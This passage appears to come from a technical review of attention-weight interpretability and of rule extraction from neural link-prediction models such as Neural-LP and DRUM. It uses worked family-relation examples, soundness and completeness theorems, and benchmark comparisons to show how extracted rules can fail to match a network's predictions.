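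Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, changed the attention weights directly. They had evidence that small words and punctuation marks, such as "of" and commas, help some language models carry information across a sentence. If this help depended on attention, giving these words more attention should increase it. They added a bonus to the words' attention scores before softmax and confirmed that the words' share of attention rose by 16–24%. GPT-2 and a LLaMA model with about a billion parameters showed no significant improvement. A larger LLaMA model did worse, though in only two runs. A fourth model, OPT-1.3B, improved at short distances and got worse at longer ones, for a net effect of about zero. Inserting new commas at clause boundaries helped some of the models. Dangal and Shakya conclude that these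 words matter because of the information in their hidden states, and much less because of how much attention they receive.

The experiment does not support a conclusion this strong. Dangal and Shakya confirmed the rise in attention only for words five positions back, while many of the null results concern words 40 to 90 positions back. They report the outcomes as changes in "degradation", which their methods section defines only as the decline of attention with distance, so it is unclear how directly they measured the models' predictions. Attention declines more slowly in OPT-1.3B than in the smaller LLaMA model, so OPT-1.3B should recall facts better if attention matters. It did in a comparison they cite, yet they say this result goes against what one would expect from attention. All the models are small by current standards.

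A second study of language models supports the same conclusion, although it measured attention without altering it. *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) compares five kinds of text inserted while a model was working. Only one kind affected the model's behaviour, and it was not the kind that received the most attention.

In *CVTA*, Joshi and Hauskrecht (2026) got the opposite result on medical data. Their network forecasts a patient's next measurements, such as blood oxygen, from the most recent readings of several dozen variables. They used Serrano and Smith's method of setting some attention weights to zero and rescaling the rest. Removing the three variables with the most attention raised the mean squared error by 0.0417, to nearly 20 times its normal level, while removing the three with the least changed it by about 0.00001. They conclude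 that the weights are faithful.

The first result is good evidence that the network depends on the variables it weights most. The second is weak evidence, because removing weights close to zero hardly changes a weighted sum. A comparison with three random variables would have been more informative, but Joshi and Hauskrecht do not report one. Still, the contrast with the 2019 text classifiers makes sense, because each item this network attends to comes from a single variable, with no mixing between variables beforehand.

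Other recent work also finds that attention can affect the output. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) uses attention to predict how much a model's output will change when part of an image is removed. The paper suggests, as an intuition rather than a proof, that this works because attention controls how much information flows from each region into the text. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) made all the attention in small transformers uniform, and the models then judged unfamiliar strings of parentheses differently. Whether attention drives the output therefore depends on what the weights multiply and on what the network does with the result.

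### Attention over known relations

In path models such as Neural-LP, the weights multiply matrices of recorded facts directly, without an encoder that first blends the relations together. A pair's score is a sum over paths, much like Tutek and Šnajder's sum over words. A single word's score could reflect the whole text, but a path depends only on the facts along it, so its contribution to the pair's score is exact.

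The 2019 tests are easy to repeat by hand on the uncle network from the previous section. At step 1, the network had weights of 0.8 for BrotherOf and 0.2 for ParentOf, and it gave Frank a score of 0.54 as Cleo's uncle. Swapping the two weights lowers the score to 0.75 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.135. With a decision threshold of 0.3, the network then no longer classifies Frank as Cleo's uncle.

Removing BrotherOf from step 1 reduces Frank's score to 0, as it should. But if we then raise ParentOf to 1 to make up for the removed weight, following Serrano and Smith, Ann's score as Cleo's uncle rises from 0.065 to 0.325, and the network wrongly identifies Ann, who is Cleo's mother, as her uncle. The rescaling causes this error by strengthening every rule that starts with ParentOf. A path model allows a cleaner test because we can delete one rule's term from the sum without changing the others.

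In such a model, attention drives the path scores. Whether it also drives the final choice of action depends on how the model uses those scores, and some models pass them through further layers first.

### When two paths fit the data equally well

The objection that different weights can give the same predictions still applies to path models, in a different form. Suppose the family's records also contain the relation GuardianOf. Ann and Bob are the legal guardians of their own children and no one else, so the matrices for GuardianOf and ParentOf are identical.

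Now take three networks that learn "x is an uncle of y" from paths of exactly two steps. At step 1 they all have weights of 0.8 for BrotherOf, 0.1 for ParentOf and 0.1 for GuardianOf. At step 2 they all give BrotherOf 0.1, but they divide the remaining 0.9 differently:

| Weight at step 2 | Parent network | Guardian network | Split network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParentOf | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| GuardianOf | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.45 |

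Frank's score as Cleo's uncle is 0.8 × (0.8 + 0.1) = 0.72 in the parent network. It is also 0.72 in the other two, because only the sum of the two weights matters when the matrices are the same. The three networks also agree on the score of every other pair in the family, so their predictions on this graph are identical. They therefore fit the data equally well, and which one training produces may depend on the random numbers it started from.

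The extracted rules differ. The top rule of the parent network is that a parent's brother is an uncle, with a confidence of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The top rule of the guardian network is that a guardian's brother is an uncle, also with a confidence of 0.64. In the split network, both rules have a confidence of 0.36, so an extraction threshold of 0.5 would produce no rules, even though the network recognises Frank as confidently as the others do.

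To see the networks produce different outputs, we need a graph where parents and guardians are different people. Suppose Hugo's mother is Gina, but his legal guardian is Kate, a family friend. Gina has a brother, Ivan, and Kate has a brother, Leo.

| Score as Hugo's uncle | Parent network | Guardian network | Split network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ivan, his mother's brother | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| Leo, his guardian's brother | 0.08 | 0.64 | 0.36 |

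With a threshold of 0.3, the parent network correctly picks Ivan, the guardian network picks Leo, and the split network picks both.

Here the weights show a difference between the networks that the predictions on the first graph could not. Each network's top rule correctly describes that network and predicts what it will do with Hugo's family. The definition of soundness also separates the networks, because it requires agreement on every dataset. "A guardian's brother is an uncle" is sound for the guardian network, but Leo's score of 0.08 shows that it is unsound for the parent network. However, the weights give no reason to believe the rule. The family's records support both rules equally, so someone who reads "a parent's brother is an uncle" from the first network learns how that network works, but cannot conclude that the data favoured parents over guardians.

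The split network also shows how a removal test can mislead. If either the parent rule or the guardian rule is removed, Frank still scores 0.36 as Cleo's uncle, which is above the threshold. A test that checks only whether the decision changes would suggest that neither rule matters, but removing both lowers his score to 0. Kadem and Zheng describe the same problem with attention heads that do the same job. In a path model, one can avoid it by measuring the change in the score, which is 0.36 for each rule, or by removing rules in groups.

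Real relations seldom coincide as perfectly as these two. But if only a handful of training examples distinguish them, training may have favored the more convincing rule by luck. Testing the network on cases like Hugo's, where the two relations differ, shows which one it relies on.

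## What is lost when weights become rules

With an extraction threshold of 0.3, the uncle network yields a single rule, that a parent's brother is an uncle, with a confidence of 0.54. Suppose the decision threshold is also 0.3, and the records include four brothers but not their parents or children. The network also gives a confidence of 0.20 to the rule that a brother is an uncle, and 0.06 to the rule that a brother's brother is an uncle. Two brother's-brother paths connect any two of the four, one through each of the remaining brothers. Each brother therefore scores 0.20 + 0.06 + 0.06 = 0.32 as the uncle of each of the others, so the network classifies him as their uncle. With only three brothers, the score would be 0.26, below the threshold.

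The attention weights produce this mistake, but the extracted rule does not show it because it leaves out two parts of the computation. The network adds up rules too weak to make the list, and it counts each of them once per matching path.

### Counting matches

Yang and colleagues describe a score as the sum of the confidences of the rules that imply an answer. This sounds as if each rule contributes once, but the matrix products count every matching path. Tena Cucala and colleagues rewrote Neural-LP's calculation to make the counting explicit. In simplified notation, their result is

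score(x, y) = Σ_r confidence(r) × matches(r, x, y)

The sum runs over all path rules r for the target relation, up to the maximum length. If the network can build the same rule in several ways, each way has its own term. The function matches(r, x, y) counts the ways to fill in the objects between x and y so that the data contains every fact in the rule's body.

A Datalog rule reduces matches(r, x, y) to a yes or a no. If Neural-LP did the same and added each rule's confidence at most once, Datalog could still reproduce its predictions exactly. This would take a longer rule for every combination of path rules whose confidences add up to more than the threshold, with all their conditions joined by "and". The number of such rules would be huge, and many would no longer be single chains. But Neural-LP counts the matches, and no such construction can reproduce the counting.

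### When the extracted rules are sound

The first theorem by Tena Cucala and colleagues is good news for rule extraction. If the extraction threshold is at least as high as the decision threshold, the extracted rules are sound, so they never derive a fact that the network does not predict. The proof is short:

1. Suppose an extracted rule derives some fact from some dataset. Its body then has at least one match there.
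2. The rule is on the list because its confidence exceeds the extraction threshold, so its confidence also exceeds the decision threshold.
3. The network adds this confidence to the fact's score at least once.
4. All the other terms in the sum are zero or positive, so they cannot lower the score.
5. The score therefore exceeds the decision threshold, and the network predicts the fact.

Step 4 needs non-negative weights, which softmax guarantees. Many graph neural networks also add up contributions from neighbouring objects, but their weights can be negative, so an extra fact can lower a score. *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules* (2024) reports that such networks, when trained without restrictions, had no sound Datalog rules.

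If the extraction threshold is below the decision threshold, the guarantee no longer holds, and an extracted rule can derive a fact that the network does not predict. Tena Cucala and colleagues show this with a network that contains one rule, R₁(x, y) ← R₂(x, y), where the rule's confidence and the decision threshold are both 0.5. Given the single fact R₂(a, a), the network computes a score of 0.5, which does not exceed the decision threshold, so it predicts nothing. With any extraction threshold below 0.5, the rule is extracted and derives R₁(a, a).

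The uncle network behaves in the same way. An extraction threshold too low for the theorem to apply can produce unsound rules, but doesn't always. With a decision threshold of 0.3 and an extraction threshold of 0.1, the list includes "brothers are uncles", which is unsound because a man with one brother scores only 0.20 as that brother's uncle, below the decision threshold. Raising the extraction threshold to 0.25, which is still too low for the theorem, leaves only the correct rule, and that rule is sound.

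Researchers have not always considered soundness when choosing the extraction threshold. *RuDaS* (2019), a set of artificial datasets and tools for testing rule learners, accepts every Neural-LP rule with a normalised confidence above 0.6, a cut-off chosen by trying a range of values. Normalisation divides each rule's confidence by the top rule's, so the cut-off has no fixed relation to any decision threshold. If the top rule had a confidence of 0.01 before normalisation, every rule above 0.006 would pass. With a decision threshold of 0.05, a single match of any of those rules would fall far short of producing a prediction.

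Yang and colleagues used Neural-LP to rank possible answers, so they did not set a decision threshold. Tena Cucala and colleagues added a threshold to get a definite set of predictions to compare with the rules. Counting matches also affects rankings. An answer with one match of a rule with confidence 0.54 ranks below an answer with ten matches of a rule with confidence 0.06.

### A network that no Datalog program matches

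A high enough extraction threshold makes the rules sound, but they may still be incomplete. The second theorem shows that no extraction method can always fix this, because for some Neural-LP networks no Datalog program is both sound and complete.

The proof needs only one example. Tena Cucala and colleagues state it with abstract letters, but it is easier to follow with a family. Suppose a network has learned to recognise full siblings from this rule alone, with a confidence of 0.5:

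FullSibling(x, y) ← ChildOf(x, z) ∧ ParentOf(z, y)

The decision threshold is 0.75. One shared parent is then too few for a prediction, and two are enough:

| Facts in the dataset | Score for Cleo and Dan | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| ChildOf(Cleo, Ann), ParentOf(Ann, Dan) | 0.5 | none |
| The same two facts, plus ChildOf(Cleo, Bob), ParentOf(Bob, Dan) | 1.0 | FullSibling(Cleo, Dan) |

Suppose that some Datalog program agreed with this network on every dataset. It would have to derive FullSibling(Cleo, Dan) from the four facts in the second row. Replacing Bob's name with Ann's in those facts turns ChildOf(Cleo, Bob) into ChildOf(Cleo, Ann) and ParentOf(Bob, Dan) into ParentOf(Ann, Dan). Both are already among the four facts, so only the two facts in the first row remain.

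Merging Ann and Bob in this way cannot stop a Datalog rule from firing, because the rule can match the renamed versions of any facts it matched before. A rule can require two arguments to be the same object by repeating a variable, but plain Datalog cannot require them to be different objects. The program therefore still derives FullSibling(Cleo, Dan) from the two facts in the first row. The network predicts nothing there, so the program is unsound, which contradicts the assumption that it agreed with the network.

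The argument does not yet cover programs with a rule that mentions Bob by name. But a finite program can mention only finitely many people, so we can repeat the argument with a second parent whom the program does not mention.

Writing the condition twice does not ensure two shared parents either, because Ann can fill the places of both z and w in the body ChildOf(x, z) ∧ ParentOf(z, y) ∧ ChildOf(x, w) ∧ ParentOf(w, y). A rule could require one shared parent of each kind if the records distinguished mothers from fathers, but ParentOf does not make that distinction.

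The example gives all other rules weights of exactly zero, which softmax never produces, but a real network can come close enough. It can divide its attention at step 1 about equally between ChildOf and a relation with no facts in this dataset, such as MarriedTo, and put nearly all its attention at step 2 on ParentOf. The scores will then be close to 0.5 and 1.0, which are on opposite sides of 0.75, so the argument still holds.

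### Two contacts with flu

Wang and colleagues proved both theorems for DRUM as well, and they illustrate the counting with a medical case. A DRUM network has learned one rule, with a confidence of 1:

Diagnose(x, y) ← Contact(x, z) ∧ Diagnose(z, y)

The network's decision threshold is 1.5. Contact with one person who has flu gives Alice a score of 1, and contact with two gives her a score of 2, so the network diagnoses her with flu only if she has had contact with at least two people who have it.

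No extraction threshold gives a good explanation of her diagnosis. At 1 or above, the list of rules is empty and the diagnosis has no explanation. Below 1, the list contains the rule above, which gives flu to anybody who has met a single flu patient. The accurate rule needs a condition that the two contacts are different people:

Diagnose(x, y) ← Contact(x, z₁) ∧ Diagnose(z₁, y) ∧ Contact(x, z₂) ∧ Diagnose(z₂, y) ∧ z₁ ≠ z₂

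The sign ≠ extends plain Datalog. *Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions* (2025) uses the same extension for a type of graph neural network. The sign helps because counting matters only until the score passes the threshold. A third contact with flu would raise Alice's score without changing her diagnosis. Wang and colleagues use this fact to prove that a finite set of longer rules with inequalities can match any DRUM network exactly.

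Such rules can be very long. If a two-step rule has a confidence of 0.008 and the decision threshold is 0.5, the rule has to match 63 times to produce a prediction by itself. Writing it with inequalities would take 63 copies of its condition and 1,953 inequalities, one for each pair of copies. The number of possible combinations of rules also grows so fast that Wang and colleagues consider full extraction difficult in practice. The alternative is to change the network so that it no longer counts matches.

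The proofs for DRUM differ only in detail from those for Neural-LP. DRUM's extraction procedure understates the confidence of some short rules, but this can only keep rules off the list, so it does not affect soundness. DRUM still counts paths despite its additional sub-models, because each one counts them in the same way.

### How many predictions the rules recover

The theorems show that rules can miss predictions, but not how often this happens in trained networks. Both groups measured how often it happens on the same 12 benchmarks, four from each of three collections: FB15k-237 (general facts from Freebase), NELL-995 (facts that a program gathered from the web) and WN18RR (relations between words). The objects in the test data do not appear in the training data.

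| | Neural-LP | DRUM |
|---|---|---|
| Measured by | Tena Cucala and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
| Longest path | 3 steps | 2 steps |
| Sub-models | 1 | 3 |
| Decision thresholds | 0.001 to 0.5 | 0.0001 to 0.1 |
| Share of predictions that the rules derive | often under 3% (FB15k-237, NELL-995); typically 5–30% (WN18RR) | under 7% on every benchmark |

In both experiments, the extraction threshold equalled the decision threshold. This is the lowest value at which the theorem guarantees soundness, so it gives the longest list of rules with that guarantee. For Neural-LP, Tena Cucala and colleagues applied the network and its rules to the same incomplete test graph, then divided the number of facts the rules derived by the number the network predicted.

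The share of Neural-LP's predictions that the rules recovered depended heavily on the threshold. On the smallest FB15k-237 benchmark, it was 4.2% at a threshold of 0.001 and 0.089% at 0.01. The highest share on any benchmark was 54%, at 0.001. At 0.5, the share was 0.0% on all twelve benchmarks. These thresholds are realistic, because on most benchmarks the threshold that gave the best classifications on validation data was between 0.001 and 1.

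Tena Cucala and colleagues attribute the pattern to the low confidence of three-step rules. The confidence of such a rule is the product of seven weights: three select the relations, three select which earlier result each step builds on, and one selects the length of the path. Few rules exceed an extraction threshold of 0.01, but the rest still contribute to the network's decisions. For example, two matches of a rule with a confidence of 0.008 are enough to pass a decision threshold of 0.01. Most of the predictions therefore come from sums of paths that are individually too weak to be extracted as rules.

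The number of relations may explain why WN18RR did better, though Tena Cucala and colleagues did not test this. The benchmarks from WN18RR have 9 to 11 relations, while those from FB15k-237 have 180 to 219. When fewer relations share the attention, each can get a larger weight, and more rules pass the threshold.

DRUM's rules derived at most 6.25% of the predictions on any benchmark at any threshold, and the share did not fall steadily as the threshold rose. The product of seven weights cannot explain this low share, because DRUM's paths have two steps and each sub-model multiplies only two weights. At a threshold of 0.0001, a rule qualifies if both weights are slightly above 0.01. Presumably most predictions come from large numbers of paths weaker than that, since softmax gives every relation a little weight. Wang and colleagues do not report how many predictions depend on repeated matches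 of one rule and how many on several rules together. These figures are not evidence that DRUM's rules are worse than Neural-LP's, because the path lengths and thresholds differ.

Coverage counts true and false predictions alike, and many of the predictions were false. On the smallest FB15k-237 benchmark, Tena Cucala and colleagues tested Neural-LP on equal numbers of true facts and randomly drawn false ones. Only 37.8% of the facts it accepted were true. Some of the predictions that the rules miss are therefore errors, such as the prediction that the four brothers are each other's uncles. Leaving out these errors helps someone who wants true rules about families, but it is the list's main shortcoming for someone who wants to know why the network made them.

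### Rules without their weights

A newer system shows that removing most of the counting does not solve the problem. Johnson, Kerce and Fekri (2025), in *GLIDR*, describe a network whose rules can branch and form loops. It combines the conditions on each object by taking the smallest value, which brings it closer to ordinary logic than adding up paths. They compared the trained network with the rules they extracted from it, averaging over ten training runs:

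| Right answer ranked first | Trained network | Extracted rules |
|---|---|---|
| Western family relations | 93.2% | 68.4% |
| Biomedical terms | 87.8% | 71.2% |
| Aboriginal Australian kinship terms | 73.5% | 61.7% |

These figures measure accuracy, not how often the rules and the network agree. But the drop shows that the conversion loses something useful, and one extracted rule for "niece" suggests how. At one point in the rule, the network had divided its attention between "aunt" and "uncle", and the extraction procedure wrote "aunt or uncle". Another condition requires that person to be somebody's brother, so the rule can never apply to an aunt. The weights combined two rules in a compromise that the written rule could not preserve.

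Johnson and colleagues also note that the scores in their comparison for other learners of this type, including Neural-LP and DRUM, come from the trained networks with all their weights. These scores don't show that the printed rules would perform as well.

Results on a different kind of data suggest that the weights can matter more than the rules. In *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?*, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) studied networks that learn rules from tables, such as "if age is low and education is high". They generated rules at random, left them fixed and trained only the weights. The resulting model was more accurate than every published rule-learning network of this type that they tested. This is only indirect evidence about Neural-LP, because tables have no paths to count. Still, if random rules can do so well with trained weights, a list of rules without weights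 may leave out most of what makes a model accurate.

### When a reported rule covers the prediction

A list of rules can have low coverage even when each rule is right about the predictions it derives. If the extraction threshold is at least the decision threshold, the soundness theorem applies to each reported rule. With a decision threshold of 0.3, for example, the rule for a parent's brother is enough by itself for the prediction that Frank is Cleo's uncle, and it would be enough in any other family.

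A rule can be enough to produce a prediction without being its main cause. Suppose the decision threshold is 0.01 and a reported rule contributes 0.02 to a score, while hundreds of weaker paths contribute 0.30. The rule is sound and derives the prediction, but it supplies only about 6% of the score, and the network would make the same prediction without it. In a path model, this share is easy to calculate by multiplying the rule's confidence by its number of matches and dividing by the total score. Neural-LP's extraction procedure does not calculate it, because the procedure uses only the weights and not the facts behind a particular prediction.

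If the extraction threshold is too low, a rule can derive the right prediction from facts that would not be enough for the network to make it. Suppose Alice has had contact with two flu patients and the network diagnoses flu. The unsound rule "contact with a flu patient means flu" gives the same diagnosis. But a doctor who relied on the rule would wrongly expect the network to diagnose flu after contact with only one patient.

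Sound rules cover only the predictions for which a single path is strong enough by itself, so these predictions are an unrepresentative sample. Someone who studied only them would conclude that the network relies on a few strong rules, although most predictions in the experiments depended on sums of weak ones.

One can also start from the prediction and look for a rule that explains it. For graph neural networks, Morris and Horrocks first check whether a simple sound rule derives the predicted fact from the data, and build a larger rule if none does. They often need the larger rule, because three of their datasets yielded almost no simple sound rules. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) similarly separates general rules from explanations of single cases, for a simple type of graph network. On PubMed, a standard test dataset, 31 general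 rules agreed with the network on 99.9% of cases, but only the explanations of single cases guarantee that meeting their conditions is sufficient for the network's answer. Sound rules from Neural-LP also come with a guarantee for each prediction they cover, but they cover very few.

In a path model, one can still explain a prediction that no reported rule covers by listing every path that contributed to its score. For two of the four brothers, the list has three entries: 0.20 for being brothers, and 0.06 for each of the other two brothers. In a graph with hundreds of relations, the list could have thousands of entries, each too small to matter alone.

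## Models built so that their rules match them

Neural-LP and DRUM add up the contributions of many paths, but each rule has to pass the extraction threshold on its own, so the extracted rules miss most of the models' predictions. Researchers can remove this mismatch by building a network that does not add up contributions, or by writing rules that include counting. Both approaches work, but they lower accuracy, make the rules harder to read or take more computing time.

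### Keeping only the strongest path

Tena Cucala and colleagues replaced every sum in Neural-LP's calculation with a maximum and called the result max-Neural-LP. Ordinary matrix multiplication adds up the products for all the objects z between x and y. Their "max-product" keeps only the largest:

(M ⊗ N)(x, y) = max_z M(x, z) · N(z, y)

The mixtures of relations change in the same way. Neural-LP would add 0.8 × BrotherOf and 0.2 × ParentOf, but max-Neural-LP takes the larger of the two entries for each pair. A pair's score is then the confidence of the strongest rule that matches it, so weaker rules and repeated matches have no effect.

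For example, the previous section's network for full siblings had only one rule, with a confidence of 0.5, that people who share a parent are full siblings.

| Facts in the dataset | Score with sums | Score with maxima |
|---|---|---|
| One shared parent | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Two shared parents | 1.0 | 0.5 |

With sums, a decision threshold of 0.75 separates full siblings from half-siblings, which no Datalog program can do. With maxima, no threshold separates them. At a threshold of 0.4, the network and the extracted rule both classify any two people with a shared parent as full siblings. At 0.75, the network predicts nothing and the list of rules is empty, so the rules match the network at both thresholds.

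Whenever max-Neural-LP predicts a fact, the fact's score exceeds the decision threshold, and this score is the confidence of a single rule that matches the data. If the extraction threshold equals the decision threshold, that rule is on the list and derives the fact. The list is therefore complete, and it is sound for the same reason as before. The rule also accounts for the whole score, whereas a rule from Neural-LP may account for only a small part of it.

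Even an exact list of rules can be too long for anyone to check by eye. The best decision thresholds for max-Neural-LP were typically around 0.00001, because the confidence of a three-step rule is still a product of seven weights. The confidences for one target relation add up to 1, so as many as 100,000 rules could pass such a threshold. Explaining a single prediction, however, requires only the strongest matching rule.

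In these experiments, the change did not make the predictions worse. Max-Neural-LP had a higher F1 score (out of 100) than Neural-LP on 11 of the 12 benchmarks, and scored 16.1 to Neural-LP's 16.3 on the other. The largest gain, from 12.3 to 60.7 on one of the NELL-995 benchmarks, is probably due largely to the choice of decision threshold, because the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises performance over many thresholds, rose only from 48.9 to 56.7. Both networks scored low overall, partly because neither can predict the many missing facts that link objects more than three steps apart.

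### What DRUM loses without counting

Wang and colleagues made two versions of the same change to DRUM, which combines several sub-models. SMDRUM uses maxima inside each sub-model but still adds up the sub-models' results, while MMDRUM uses maxima throughout.

The remaining sum lets SMDRUM require two conditions at once. Suppose one sub-model gives 0.4 to people born in a country, another gives 0.4 to people who live there, and the decision threshold for citizenship is 0.7. SMDRUM then predicts citizenship only for people who meet both conditions:

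CitizenOf(x, y) ← BornIn(x, y) ∧ LivesIn(x, y)

MMDRUM takes the larger of the two values, which is 0.4 whether a person meets one condition or both. It can accept everyone who meets either condition or reject them all, but it cannot require both.

In return, MMDRUM's rules are easy to extract. The procedure builds each rule one relation at a time, multiplying the weights as it goes. No weight is larger than 1, so once the product is too low, the procedure can drop the partial rule and any longer rule that starts with it. Extraction took less than ten seconds on each of the 12 benchmarks. For SMDRUM, an exact procedure has to consider combinations of paths from all the sub-models. With three sub-models and paths of up to three steps, it had not finished after three hours on the smallest FB15k-237 benchmark.

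Wang and colleagues compared the three versions on a dataset of family relations and on these benchmarks, which come in four sizes (v1 to v4) for each collection. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, averaged where a row covers several benchmarks.

| | DRUM | SMDRUM | MMDRUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k-237, v1–v4 | 53.9 | 52.7 | 52.7 |
| NELL-995, v1 | 85.4 | 81.4 | 31.9 |
| NELL-995, v2–v4 | 70.2 | 70.1 | 70.2 |
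| WN18RR, v1–v4 | 66.7 | 61.0 | 56.7 |
| Family relations | 89.4 | 90.1 | 93.1 |

MMDRUM's poor result on NELL-995 v1 is weak evidence against maxima. Every fact that MMDRUM accepted there was true, but it found only 19% of the true facts, against 76% for DRUM. Neural-LP, which adds up its paths, did even worse, with an F1 score of 23.0. The threshold again explains part of the gap between MMDRUM and DRUM, since their areas under the precision-recall curve are closer (66.9 and 84.4). By that measure, MMDRUM's advantage on family relations almost disappears (94.4 against 94.3).

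The loss on WN18RR is better evidence that making the rules match reduces accuracy. MMDRUM scored between 6 and 14 points below DRUM on all four benchmarks, mostly because it accepted more false facts. On v2, only 57.3% of the facts it accepted were true, compared with 100% for DRUM. Counting paths may help here, because true facts may tend to have several paths supporting them, and a maximum cannot distinguish many paths from one. Even with exactly matching rules, MMDRUM did far better on WN18RR than Neural-LP, the network that started this family of methods, which averaged 23.3.

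The exact match does not make the rules true of the world. One rule from an MMDRUM network trained on NELL-995 is

PersonBornInCity(x, y) ← PersonBornInLocation(x, y)

The network treats every recorded birthplace as a city, including any that are countries. Longer rules are also not always more informative. SMDRUM produced a rule that x is y's sister if x is a sister of y's sister and a sister of somebody whose brother is y, but the second condition adds almost nothing. Wang and colleagues consider many of these longer rules irrelevant and suspect that the network had fitted chance patterns in the training data.

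### Rules that count up to a limit

The alternative is to leave DRUM unchanged and add inequalities to the rules, as in the rule about two different contacts with flu. Wang and colleagues call these "multipath" rules. They can require a path to match at least a given number of times, and a finite set of them can match any DRUM network exactly.

Such a rule can describe how the uncle network, with its decision threshold of 0.3, came to classify four brothers as each other's uncles. Each pair needed the direct link and both paths through the other brothers, so the exact rule is

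UncleOf(x, y) ← BrotherOf(x, y) ∧ BrotherOf(x, z₁) ∧ BrotherOf(z₁, y) ∧ BrotherOf(x, z₂) ∧ BrotherOf(z₂, y) ∧ z₁ ≠ z₂

This rule is implausible as a fact about families, but unlike the list of ordinary rules, it shows how the network goes wrong.

To extract all such rules, the procedure first finds the total weight of each path rule by adding up its weights over all the ways the network can build it. It then finds the smallest number of matches of that rule that would exceed the decision threshold on their own. For a path of two or more steps, this number is the threshold divided by the weight, rounded down, plus one. A one-step path can match only once, so its limit is one. Finally, the procedure tries every combination of match counts up to these limits and keeps those whose total weight exceeds the threshold.

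For the six path rules in the uncle network, in the order of the earlier table, the limits are 1, 1, 3, 6, 1 and 21. Each count can also be zero, so even this network, with only two relations, has 2 × 2 × 4 × 7 × 2 × 22 = 4,928 combinations to check. The smallest FB15k-237 benchmark has 180 relations, and DRUM can follow each of them in either direction. This gives about 130,000 path rules of one or two steps, and at least 2 to the power of 130,000 combinations.

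Nobody could run the procedure on a network of that size. Many of the combinations are redundant, because adding matches to an already sufficient combination changes nothing. Wang and colleagues name better pruning as their first priority for future work.

### Rules for one dataset

Most of those combinations never occur in a particular graph, so Wang and colleagues also give a procedure that starts from one dataset and the facts the network predicts from it. For each predicted fact, the procedure finds every path between the two objects, up to the maximum length, and counts how many follow each sequence of relations. It turns these counts into the condition of a multipath rule. If a count exceeds the number of matches that would be enough alone, the procedure reduces it to that number.

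For Frank and Cleo, there is only one path, so the procedure returns the correct rule about a parent's brother. For two of the four brothers, it returns the counting rule above. The rules are sound on any dataset, but are guaranteed to cover all the network's predictions only on the dataset they came from. New facts can lead to predictions that no existing rule covers, so the method suits data that rarely change.

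The procedure took less than three minutes on every benchmark. It was slowest on NELL-995 v1, although that benchmark has few facts, because some of its objects have hundreds of links. The procedure had to handle as many as 1.5 million paths of up to three steps.

These rules are sound, but each one includes every path between the two objects, even when one strong path would have been enough. The rule's condition is sufficient for the prediction, but a reader cannot tell which parts of it the network needed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that rules with so many conditions may be hard to interpret. A developer could shorten a rule by deleting weak paths as long as the remaining weights still add up to more than the threshold, and the shorter rule would also be sound.

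### Letting the rules decide

Yang and Song avoid the mismatch differently. After training, they replace NLIL's mixtures of relations with its extracted rules. The mixtures then make no decisions, so the rules do not need to describe them.

This approach can work well when good rules exist. Yang and Song tested NLIL on Visual Genome, a collection of images with labels for the objects and the relations between them. The task was to identify an object from its relations to the others in the image, choosing from 150 kinds of object. NLIL's rules ranked the right label first in 51% of cases, compared with 53% for a network that used visual features and 40% for a baseline that relied on which objects most often occur in a given relation. But when the rules' first choice was wrong, their next four rarely included the right label. It was among their top five in 52% of cases, compared with 81% for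 the visual network.

NLIL's scores may still depend partly on counting. In its published formulas, a condition's score grows with the number of matching paths, even when every weight is 0 or 1. An object with two matches can therefore rank above an object with one, and the printed rule does not show this effect.

Yang and Song do not compare the accuracy of NLIL's rules with that of the trained mixtures, so it is unknown how much accuracy is lost in the conversion. Johnson and colleagues made this comparison for GLIDR, the network whose rules can branch and form loops, and found that the extracted rules were substantially less accurate. On Aboriginal Australian kinship terms, GLIDR's extracted rules still ranked the right answer first in 61.7% of cases, compared with 46% for DRUM with all its weights.

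Johnson and colleagues also found that the result depends on how the rules are extracted. One method takes the relation with the largest weight at each position. Another takes the top relations that together hold 25% of the weight and joins them with "or". When the weights are concentrated, both methods give the same rule; otherwise, the second gives a looser one. No single method worked best for all the rules, and they suggest searching for a good extraction in each case.

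This finding is awkward if the network makes the decisions, because two people could extract different rules from the same weights and both present them as the network's reasons. If the rules make the decisions, choosing an extraction method is just part of building the model, and developers can choose by testing which rules predict best.

Even when a model's rules match it, a decision may involve more than one rule. GLIDR learns eight rules for each relation and ranks answers by a weighted sum of their scores, with larger weights for rules that did better on validation data. Johnson and colleagues kept these weights when they tested the extracted rules.

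GLIDR can also misapply rules that contain loops. It keeps a set of candidates for each position in a rule and removes those that have no partner in a neighbouring position. This is exact for chains and branching rules, but it can accept a loop that isn't there. Suppose a rule requires a manager to supervise three colleagues who pass work to one another in a closed loop. If the manager instead supervises six people who pass work around a ring of six, each of them receives work from somebody and passes it on to somebody. GLIDR therefore removes no candidates and accepts the case, although no three of the six form a loop. A conventional logic program applying the same rule would reject it.

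### Graph neural networks and negative weights

Graph neural networks can have negative weights, so a new fact can cancel a prediction, a problem that path models avoid. Suppose a network adds 0.6 to the score for "siblings" when two people share a parent, subtracts 0.01 for each of their colleagues, and predicts "siblings" if the score is at least 0.5. The rule that people who share a parent are siblings then matches the network's predictions for a pair with up to ten colleagues, but not for a pair with eleven. The rule is therefore unsound, because a sound rule must hold on every dataset.

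*Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules* turns this idea into a general test. The researchers look for a chain of weights through which added facts can lower a predicate's score without limit. If such a chain exists, no Datalog rule for that predicate is sound, because adding enough facts of the right kind will always stop the network from predicting what the rule concludes. They found such a chain for every predicate in every network they trained in the usual way.

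This happened even when the task was designed to be easy. For one dataset, the researchers took a graph of relations between words and added the conclusions of simple rules of the form "if R(x, y), then S(x, y)". The trained network classified 99.66% of the test facts correctly, yet none of the rules used to create the data was sound for the network. High accuracy on data produced by a rule therefore doesn't prove that the network follows the rule everywhere.

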